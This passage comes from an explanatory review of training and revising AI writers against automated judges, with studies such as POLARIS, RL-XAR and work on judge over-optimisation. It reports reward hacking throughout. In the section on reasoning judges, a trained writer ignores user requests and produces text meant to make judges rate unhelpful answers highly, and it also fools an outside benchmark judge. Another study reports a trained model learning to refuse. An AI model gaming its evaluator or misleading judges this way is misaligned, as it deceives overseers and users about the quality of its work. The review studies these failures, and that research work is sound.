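The clearest evidence of real improvement comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They built their judge by searching for a rubric whose scores predicted how many citations a paper would have a year after its release. The resulting rubric had more than 60 questions, ranging from the clarity of the problem to the honesty of the results section. A writer then revised papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences for up to 120 steps, starting each step from the best-scoring version so far. It could replace passages of text but not the tables of results.

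People with a doctorate in machine learning, or working towards one, compared 364 of the revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. Three people read each pair, and at least two of them preferred the revision in 287 cases, or 79%. Zhao and colleagues say readers preferred the revised papers 79% of the time, but that figure counts majorities. About 74% of the individual choices went to the revision, which is still a large preference, especially since Zhao and colleagues consider most of the originals well written.

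The comparison doesn't show how much the citation rubric contributed. Without it, borderline papers gained 1.24 points instead of 3.33, but those scores came from the rubric itself, so a model that had seen it was bound to have an advantage. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask readers to compare the revised papers with papers that a model had revised without the rubric. Generic revision produced half or more of the gain for the patents, and the same could be true for the papers.

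Readers also had no way to check whether every sentence was still true. Zhao and colleagues told the writer not to change the science, but they acknowledge that the writer could have introduced subtle inaccuracies. A reader who prefers a clearer account of a method may not notice if it no longer describes what the researchers did.

As in the conference simulation, some papers' scores stayed low. Papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected finished with lower scores than borderline ones, mainly because they started lower. They gained less than borderline papers with OpenAI's o3 (2.98 points versus 3.33) but more with Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.34 versus 2.86). Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower final scores to weaknesses in the research that no rewriting can repair, which is plausible, but these scores don't demonstrate it.

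### Real gains, inflated gains and declines

A rise in the judge's score can reflect a real gain, in which human readers also find the text better, or an inflated one, in which they see less improvement than the judge or none. A score that stays high can also conceal a decline. The judge's scores rose over the course of every loop below, although they had levelled off by the last rewrite of the GPT-3.5 essays:

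| Texts and loop | What people found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-3.5, first rewrite | Some improvement | Real gain |
| Essays, GPT-3.5, middle rewrites | Better grammar and punctuation, little else | Inflated gain |
| Essays, GPT-3.5, last rewrite | Lower scores | Decline |
| Essays, GPT-4 | Improvement, but less than the judge's scores implied | Partly inflated gain |
| Translations, self-scored | No measurable improvement | Inflated gain |
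| Papers revised for predicted citations | Revision preferred in 79% of pairs | Real gain of unknown size |
| Papers in the simulated conference | 81 of 174 dropped criticisms resolved | Can't tell |
| Patent drafts | No ratings before and after revision | Can't tell |
| Papers edited for ten rounds | No human ratings | Can't tell |

Autoreason belongs with the last two rows, because only language models have ranked its results.

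The only clear decline comes from the weakest model on the list, but differences in the revision method and the human tests could also explain why the revised conference papers did so much better than the essays. The program revising the papers edited passage by passage and kept the best version at each step, while the essay loop replaced the whole text every time, regardless of the new score. Readers of the papers saw both versions side by side, which makes a small improvement easier to notice than when each grader scores only one version, as with the essays.

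The essay graders also scored every round, so Pan and colleagues could see the scores start to fall. Zhao and colleagues' readers saw only the original and final versions of each paper, and could have preferred the final one even if an intermediate version was better.

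## Training writers against automated judges

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn a trick that raises those scores and use it in everything it writes. The studies below train models either by scoring several drafts against each other or by having a judge choose between two.

### Scoring drafts in groups

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics. For each prompt, the writer produces a group of drafts, often eight. The judge gives each draft a score, r, and a program turns the scores into advantages:

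advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token in a draft more likely if the draft's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose five stories score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.14, so their advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. A judge that scored every story 0.2 lower would produce the same advantages, so uniform harshness doesn't affect training. But scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 would produce the same advantages too, even though gaps that small are often noise. If all five stories get the same score, the writer learns nothing from them.

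Training limits how much any one batch of drafts can change the writer. With a common setting, a good draft stops raising a token's probability once that probability has risen 20% since the draft was written, for example from 10% to 12%. The next batch starts from the new probability, so small changes can add up to a large one over many batches.

A judge that only compares pairs doesn't produce scores, so the program has to derive them. *Rewarding Creativity* picks one draft from each group at random. Each of the others gets +1 if the judge prefers it to that draft and −1 if not. With eight drafts this takes seven comparisons, but if the random draft is the best or worst of the eight, the other seven all get the same reward. Comparing every pair avoids this but takes 28 comparisons.

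### Learning from new pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the writer on pairs without giving either text a score. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the writer now gives a text, and P₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the writer gives it. The copy is usually made before this training begins. The loss has the same form as the one for reward models, but with β times the expression in square brackets in place of the difference between two scores. That expression measures how far the writer has moved towards the chosen text and away from the rejected one.

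A smaller β lets the writer move further from its starting point. To reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, the expression in brackets has to reach 10 if β is 0.1, but 50 if β is 0.02. If the change comes entirely from a chosen story of 1,000 tokens, each token has to become about 1% more likely when β is 0.1, and about 5% more likely when β is 0.02.

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO, the writer produces two new texts for each prompt during training, and the judge picks the better one. The pairs therefore reflect the writer's current output, but that output becomes less and less like the texts the judge was trained on.

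### Merits minus faults

*POLARIS* shows that a reward for fiction may need much more than a judge's score. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They took 1,388 short stories from published anthologies and had a language model write a prompt that could have produced each one. Training cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

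The judge awards up to 100 points for six merits, such as narrative arc and voice. It deducts up to 151 points for ten faults, such as incoherence, stock phrases and predictable plots, and must quote an example of each fault. It can also add or deduct up to 8 points for anything the rubric doesn't cover. Training raised the average score from 18.5 to 52.1 when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubric. Merits rose from about 63 to 78 points and deductions for faults fell from 45 to 26, so more than half of the gain came from fewer faults.

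During training, a program divides the judge's score by 108, the maximum, and combines the result with checks that need no judge:

reward = (quality × gate − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error) × length factor

The repetition term counts repeated lines and repeated four-word sequences. The length error is 0 within a tolerance around the requested length and grows outside it. The gate reduces credit for quality as repetition increases, and removes it if the length is badly wrong. The length factor is the square root of the actual length divided by the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. Nearly empty outputs receive a further penalty, which is left out of the formula above.

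Suppose the prompt asks for 2,000 words and the judge gives three stories 54 points each:

| Story | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2,000 words, no repetition | 0.50 |
| 825 words, no repetition | 0.06 |
| 2,000 words, second half copied from the first | about −0.42 |

The last story uses the trick that worked well on e-rater, the essay-scoring program, but here scores lower than a story with no merit points and no faults would.

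### How the researchers changed the reward

The length factor and one of the ten faults address problems that appeared during training. Very short stories got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault. A strong penalty for the wrong length often made training unstable, so the researchers chose the gentler square root.

This worked for the lengths used in training, which went up to 4,000 words. When prompts asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the trained model wrote 72% of the requested length on average, compared with 88% for the untrained model. The reward may still have slightly favoured shorter stories, although training included no stories of 8,000 words or more.

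The other problem was that models trained to score well on the merits wrote ornate prose, so the researchers added a fault called "overwrought language", worth up to 20 points. It covers strained metaphors, phrases that sound literary but mean nothing, and too many figures of speech in a row, even if each one is good.

The new penalty had little visible effect. GPT-5.4 also scored stories from before and after training on another rubric, EQ-Bench Longform, where each fault runs from 0 to 20 and higher is worse:

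| Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurish | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 |

The small changes don't prove that the penalty was useless, because the ornate style might have become worse without it. The researchers suggest that the style may be more deeply built into the base model than the other faults.

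A much heavier penalty for forced metaphor could have rewarded dull writing. The researchers also trained a version of the model only to imitate the published stories. Its writing was bad and far too long, but it used hardly any metaphors. EQ-Bench Longform's usual formula gives forced metaphor five times the weight of any other item, so this version scored 41.9, better than the untrained model's 32.2. With equal weights, it scored 26.0 and the untrained model scored 42.6.

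### A human story in every group

As training continues, a writing model's drafts can become so similar that their scores barely differ. To counter this, *POLARIS* adds the published story for each prompt to a group of five drafts by the model. Training calculates how likely the model would have been to produce each word of the published story, then makes those words more or less likely, as it does with the model's own drafts.

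The human story doesn't affect the group's average or standard deviation. If the five drafts score 0.3 to 0.7, as in the earlier example, and the human story scores 0.7, its advantage would normally be 1.41. The program multiplies this by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 of 160 training steps, so the advantage is at most 0.57. Unlike best-of-n, this method lets the writer learn from a text it might never have produced.

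Most of the improvement came without the human stories. Ordinary GRPO, with six drafts by the model in each group, raised the rubric score from 18.5 to 49.7, and training with the human stories raised it to 52.1. The difference was larger for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the score was 44.1 with them and 37.7 without. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance could explain the smaller difference and perhaps some of the larger one.

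### What readers thought of the trained model

Two people with copy-editing or freelance writing experience rated texts by three models on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each text. The 20 prompts asked for stories and other pieces, such as a wedding speech. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model beat the untrained one 67.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. It was level with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size.

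Automated judges rated the trained model more favourably. The researchers report Elo ratings from Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the training reward, and from Claude Sonnet 5, which had played no part in training. Converted into expected win rates, they can be compared with the human result:

| Trained model against | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 86% | 80% | 67.5% |
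| Qwen3.5-27B | 70% | 61% | 51% |

The prompts were not all the same, and noise in the human ratings pulls the win rates based on them towards 50%. The raters' scores for the same text differed by 1.13 points on average. But we would expect this order if the writer had partly learned to produce what its own judge scores highly. Claude Sonnet 5 might score some of the same qualities highly.

The raters' comments also fit the small change in purple prose. They liked the trained model's voice and atmosphere but complained about jargon, mismatched metaphors and contradictory details. The wedding speech got 95 out of 100 from its automated judge. One rater gave it 5, while the other gave it 2 and complained about its metaphors.

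### Two other writers that people rated

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Alibaba researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories. Human annotators preferred the trained model to the version before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons, preferred the earlier version in 17.5%, and called the rest ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

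The researchers also tested whether the choice of judge affected the writer. Their generative reward model, which writes an analysis before its verdict, agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, while a scalar reward model agreed on only 54.1%. They trained one writer with each judge, using the same method, and human annotators preferred the writer trained with the generative model 62.7% of the time. The more accurate judge produced the better writer in this case, but 54.1% is hardly better than guessing, so the result doesn't show what happens when both judges are fairly accurate.

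*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own rubric. A language model lists 15 to 20 qualities that matter for that request, merges them into five to eight, and describes what earns each score. The writer sees the rubric before it writes, and the judge uses the same rubric to set the reward.

Zhao and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench from 0.681 to 0.863. Most of the gain came from first training the model, with the rubrics in its input, to imitate a larger model's high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047. When they instead generated each rubric in a single step, reinforcement learning added the same 0.047 but the final score was only 0.766, so the quality of the rubrics made a bigger difference than the reinforcement learning.

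Four human experts rated anonymised answers from before and after the whole process. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708, almost as large a gain as on the automated test. But the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the automated judges, so their ratings confirm that the answers met those criteria better, not that people would have preferred them without a rubric.

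### Accurate judges that trained worse writers

The three studies above compare a finished writer with an earlier one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) instead follows short-story writers throughout training, using a language model as its reference standard.

The researchers trained that reference model, built on Qwen3-32B, on 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench, so it learned to judge stories from Reddit votes. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of 1,000 other pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, unlike the ones from the trained writers.

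The reference model then labelled more pairs of human stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to give a verdict directly, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the reference model's verdict. On a fixed set of pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size.

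Each judge then trained a writer through online DPO, and the reference model compared the writer's stories every ten steps. The table shows how far the peak Elo rating of the writer trained by an answer-only judge exceeded that of the writer trained by a reasoning judge. Sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Writer | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
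| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the whole interval is above zero. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals don't account for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each writer only once.

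The answer-only judges may lead because they were trained differently. Another test avoids this problem by comparing reasoning judges saved at different stages of the same training. The judge saved after 250 steps was 79.2% accurate and the one saved after 300 steps was 82.3% accurate, but here too the less accurate judge trained the better writer, though this is only one comparison.

The judge's accuracy did help somewhat. Writers trained against judges that had learned from the reference's labels peaked higher than writers trained against untrained judges. Larger judges also tended to train better writers, even among judges already larger than the writer.

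### Writers that peaked and declined

The average writer lost 60 Elo points between its peak and the end of training with an answer-only judge, and 130 with a reasoning judge. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the writer and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. From step 320 to step 460, the writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. The drop in the reference rating means the final writer would win about 15% of comparisons with the version from step 320.

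The ratings moved around a lot, and this writer was still at 577 ten steps before the end. But the direction is clear, and it matches the pattern Gao and colleagues described as over-optimisation.

With reasoning judges of that size, the larger writers declined sooner. The two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at about step 130. A more capable writer may find a judge's weaknesses faster, although Gao and colleagues saw no such difference between their two writers.

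All of these ratings depend on the vote-trained reference model, so the researchers had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best writers in two settings. It picked the writer trained by the answer-only judge in 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other, for a total of 42 out of 80 (52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%).

This suggests that the size of the lead depends on the judge, but it doesn't establish which kind of judge is better, and the researchers call it inconclusive. In those two settings, the reference model's ratings imply about 60 wins out of 80, well outside the interval. The reference model also answers without reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that it may share some preferences with the answer-only judges.

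### Reasoning judges and misleading text

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) seems to have found the opposite. The study used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, from 0 to 9. It then used these judges to train writers through GRPO on general requests, only some of which were for creative writing.

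With judges that didn't reason, most writers eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge, while the reference's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these high-scoring writers. In all of them, the writer didn't do what the user asked and instead produced text aimed at making the judge see an unhelpful response as the right one. The reference model still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about the pattern.

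The same outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a widely used test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The trained writer was built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, yet it won about 90% of the time on the creative-writing section, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and just behind OpenAI's o3. By these scores alone, it would have seemed one of the best creative writers of its time.

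The misleading text probably worked on the reference, gpt-oss-120b, because Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning as well as its scores. When they skipped that step for a judge of 4 billion parameters, its agreement with the reference hardly changed (85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But writers trained with such judges scored well with their own judge and poorly with the reference. Imitating the reference's reasoning may therefore have given the judges the same weaknesses, so a writer that exploited a judge could also exploit the reference.

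The study differs from the October one in several ways:

| | October 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General requests |
| Reference standard | Qwen3-32B trained on forum votes, answers directly | gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring |
| How reasoning judges learned | Rewarded for the reference's verdict | Imitated the reference's reasoning, then rewarded for its score |
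| Judge's usual output | The better of two texts | A score from 0 to 9 |
| Training the writer | Online DPO | GRPO |

The reasoning judges in the October study had no reasoning from the reference to imitate. The March study's closest match, the judges trained without imitation, also failed to train writers that the reference rated highly. The two studies' results may therefore be compatible.

The studies also agree that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how useful it is for training. In the March study, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but didn't reason agreed with the reference more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9). But writers trained by the larger judge still ended with low scores from the reference.

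Text can mislead a judge without addressing it. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models often rate pseudo-literary nonsense highly, even with their reasoning features turned on. A writer trained on rewards from such a model could learn to produce this nonsense. That might explain some of the empty, literary-sounding phrases in AI fiction, but the finding doesn't show where any particular writer learned them.

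### Loss of variety

A writer can also raise its score by finding one kind of text that the judge likes and always producing it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cites Chung and colleagues' (2025) finding that optimising for preferred texts can reduce variety in style, and reports an extreme case of its own. When the writer and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak shared an opening line. The reference model still rated this writer above its counterpart trained by a reasoning judge.

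Part of the cause is that a small preference can have a large effect. Suppose training maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original writer. The best possible writer then produces each text with probability proportional to

P₀(text) × e^(score / λ)

Suppose the original writer uses two opening lines equally often, and the judge scores stories with one of them 0.01 higher. If λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best writer uses the favoured line 52% of the time. If λ is 0.01, that rises to 73%, and with no KL penalty the best writer always uses the favoured line. Real training stops well short of this, but neither *POLARIS* nor Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty in their main runs.

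The judge can't correct repetition across stories because it evaluates only one or two at a time. An opening line that works well once will keep getting high scores, however many other stories start with it. Human raters can miss it too if they score each text separately. The rater who gave the wedding speech in the *POLARIS* evaluation 5 out of 5 called it "perfectly serviceable", but added that the different models' speeches looked generic side by side.

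## Correcting a proxy and checking it during optimisation

As a writer improves, its texts become less like those its judge rated accurately. One remedy is to correct the judge during training. In autumn 2026, researchers at Meta published a method for this, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics). It needs no new human ratings because it uses published writing as its example of quality. Li and colleagues describe it in *Aligning Autoresearch*, alongside the loop for building test problems. One of the researchers, Jason Weston, announced the method by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

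### How RL-XAR learns its rubrics

The main test uses computer-science papers. The researchers remove one section from a paper, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and a model reads the rest and writes a replacement of about the same length. This gives two versions of the section, one by the paper's authors and one by the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Ordinary judges chose the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When the judge used a rubric that a model had generated for each paper, the AI section scored higher every time. These rubrics listed the paper's main claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that crammed in the whole paper and penalised the authors for leaving things out.

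RL-XAR revises the instructions for generating rubrics until the human sections score higher:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and follows the instructions to write a rubric with four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores both sections from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program averages the scores and reduces the result if the section is much too long or too short.
3. Another model sees the scores and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the papers where the human section did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the human section's favour.
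4. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers keep the best instructions.

The model that rewrites the instructions never receives the sections. It also has a limit of about 1,600 words, so it can't keep adding rules for particular papers. Its prompt calls for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

The researchers learned the instructions from eight papers and checked them on five others. On those five, the human sections started 4.2 points behind the AI sections and were 2.8 points ahead in the best round. The human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the AI average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change came from marking the AI sections down.

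The learned instructions give the most weight to including only what belongs in the section. A single minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10. An abstract loses marks for exact results, and a related-work section loses marks for any mention of the paper's own method. This targets a weakness in the AI sections. But many good abstracts give the main result as a number, and many good related-work sections explain how the new method differs from earlier ones, so applying these rules strictly would penalise some good writing.

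### Training the writer against them

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model applied the learned rubrics and supplied the reward. The researchers then learned a second set of rubrics against the improved writer and trained it again. They learned a third set for evaluation only. GPT-5.6, which had not supplied any rewards, scored the results on a scale where the human section gets 10:

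| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training shows why the method needs repeating. The writer came to score higher than the human text on the rubrics it trained on, but it lost a third of its score on the second set and stayed level on the third. The second round recovered the loss on the second set and raised the score on the third.

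Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts their Qwen model first with 9.6 and Claude 5.5 Opus second with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score comes from the first set of rubrics, which the Qwen model had trained on. The two models tie on the third set, which neither had trained on, and that is still a strong result for a model of Qwen's size.

The researchers also ran one round of training on each of two other tasks. In one, the model continued novels by early Pulitzer winners and Nobel laureates, and its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. In the other, it wrote sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles, and its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

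The model's lack of knowledge may explain more of the weaker results on the Wikipedia task than a weak judge does. A Wikipedia section depends on facts that the model has to recall, and rewarding better writing doesn't teach it those facts. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge used in training was too weak for the task, and it did measure less than half the gap between human and AI text that GPT-5.6 measured. But it also measured only about half the gap on stories, where training worked well.

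Raters preferred the trained model to its untrained version by 16 to 2 on paper sections and 19 to 1 on stories. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 16 to 2 only about once in 760 tries. The raters didn't know which model had written which text, but they were the researchers themselves, and the paper sections came from their own papers. They knew what the method was supposed to fix, so they could have favoured texts that showed the fix. They didn't compare the trained model's texts with the human originals or with texts by leading models, so these 38 judgements are good evidence that the model improved, but not that it writes as well as an expert.

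### Quality or signs of a human author

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's text is better in every pair. *POLARIS* also trains on published stories, but its judge scores them like any other draft.

The assumption holds less well as the AI writer improves. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a blind comparison of MFA-trained writers and AI imitators of well-known authors, similar to the earlier one. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI worked from a prompt, but they preferred the AI version in 62% after fine-tuning. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI version in both cases.

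If RL-XAR had used these texts, its assumption would have contradicted the experts in about 17% of the first group of pairs and 62% of the second. RL-XAR keeps looking for differences until it can't find any. Early differences are likely to include real faults in the AI text. Once the writer is about as good as the expert, the remaining differences may only show that a person wrote the text, or that someone wrote it a century ago, since the novels were all old enough to be out of copyright.

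Li and colleagues provide some evidence that their rubrics measure more than authorship. They compared GPT-5.6's sections with human sections from papers of high, medium and low quality. The human sections scored higher by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively, whereas a rubric that only detected human authors would have given all three groups a similar lead. However, the researchers used quality scores from Muse Spark 1.1 to choose which papers counted as expert writing, and probably to form the three groups too. The same model was the judge when they learned the first rubrics, so the comparison may partly show that its judgments are consistent with each other.

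The second set of rubrics calls for caution for a different reason. Eight of the ten AI writers in the full results, including the untrained Qwen model, scored higher on it than the human text. The researchers learned these rubrics to expose one writer's weaknesses, and the rubrics don't seem to rank expert writing first in general.

The trained writer's style also drifted in ways its story rubrics missed:

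| | Human | Untrained | Trained | Trained with a style check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The model wrote shorter sentences than the novelists before training and much longer ones after it. The style check, a small program, corrected most of this drift by comparing 12 features of each passage with the human original. It gives full marks for a feature within one standard deviation of the human value and fewer marks outside that range. The rubric score was the same with and without the check, so the rubrics did not favour human sentence lengths over the longer ones. But the check rewards resemblance to a human text, so it could discourage a good passage that uses short sentences.

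High accuracy on pairs of human and AI texts isn't enough to show that a judge can assess quality. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models to judge research proposals. The models agreed with human experts on 100% and 98% of 50 pairs of human and AI proposals. But when one proposal came from an accepted conference paper and the other from a rejected one, they picked the accepted one only 67% and 68% of the time. They may have learned to recognise human authors, since some of their training pairs set a human proposal against an AI one, or the human proposals may have been much better.

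A more direct test would use pairs in which the AI's text is better, because a rubric that only recognised human authors would get them wrong. Li and colleagues don't report such a test, but they could build one by pairing weak human sections with AI sections that professional editors had improved.

### What other corrections remove and leave

Other methods correct different errors:

| Correction | What it reduces | What it leaves |
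|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels on current output | Errors on kinds of text the writer has only recently begun to produce | The labellers' own mistakes, and tricks too rare to appear in the sample |
| Written feedback from experts | The same errors, and scores that are right for the wrong reasons | The experts' personal tastes |
| Several judges | Errors peculiar to one judge | Errors the judges share |
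| A limit on drift from the starting model | How far the writer can exploit any error | All the judge's errors, while also blocking some real improvements |

Shifting all of a judge's scores to correct for harshness, as Sunkavalli did with essays, wouldn't help here because the same draft would still score highest.

### Fresh labels on current output

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers keep collecting preference labels. In each of four rounds, they trained a small writer against a reward model, collected new labels on the writer's latest answers and retrained the reward model. The writer answered general instructions, and a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

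The gap between the reward model's scores and the reference scores narrowed with each round. Retraining on the labels from every round worked better than retraining on only the newest labels. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The most reliable approach was to start each round from the original writer and train it against the improved reward model. Over-optimised writers that were trained further often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved.

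### Written feedback on stories

A preference label doesn't explain why one text is better. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether written criticism helps. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and a second copy of it served as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert, reviewing each story in detail before scoring it out of 100. The experiment shows how well a judge that is cheaper to run can learn from a more expensive one, but Opus's reviews and scores may differ from a human editor's.

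Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points. Ye and Benton measured how much of that gain they could get with far fewer expert reviews:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Share of the gain | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no feedback | 8% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B with rubrics based on the reviews | up to 35% | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the reviews, smaller sets | about 80% | 31 |
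| Qwen3-8B trained on the reviews, largest set | 100% | 39 |

The written reasons made a large difference. When the researchers trained a judge on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest set of reviews, the writer began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update.

New rubrics hardly helped after the first update, whereas RL-XAR's second round brought a clear improvement. The size of the judge may explain the difference. Ye and Benton's judge had 8 billion parameters, while Meta's had 2.4 trillion. Li and colleagues also tried a judge with 27 billion parameters, and it ranked AI stories above human ones even with the learned rubrics. A small judge may not be able to apply a good rubric, in which case rewriting the rubric won't help much.

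Even the rubric method used about 3,000 expert reviews. At ten minutes each, that would be 500 hours of work for a human editor. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe another risk. When developers update the rubrics and the writer together, each responds to the other's mistakes, and the criteria can gradually drift from their original purpose.

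### Several judges

Averaging several judges works well if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0, averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third. If ρ is 0.34, it cuts the variance only to 0.56 of its original value, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.34 of that value.

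Researchers have found correlations of about this size. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others. In the product study, however, the panel of 21 judges did better than any of its members, so a panel can still be useful. Neither study tested judgements of prose.

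Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, and the error can't be detected from their scores alone. Suppose every judge gives ornate stories two points too many. The scores would be the same if ornate stories really were two points better, and the judges would agree closely in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

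A writer can also exploit a panel of judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models as the reward. The reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges shared a doubt, a model trained with them learned to refuse, and using a panel didn't prevent this.

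### Limits on drift

The usual way to keep a writer near its starting point is to subtract a penalty from the judge's score:

reward = score − β × log(P(text) / P₀(text))

P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current and original writers would produce the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001. In their first round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, where the penalty averaged only 0.02 points.

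A larger β would have kept the writer closer to the original, but it would have discouraged better ways of writing dialogue as well as new tricks. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. Limiting how much text can change in each round of a revision loop would have a similar effect. It might have saved the choral speaking student's joke, but it could also have stopped a writer from replacing a bad opening.

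### A worked checking procedure

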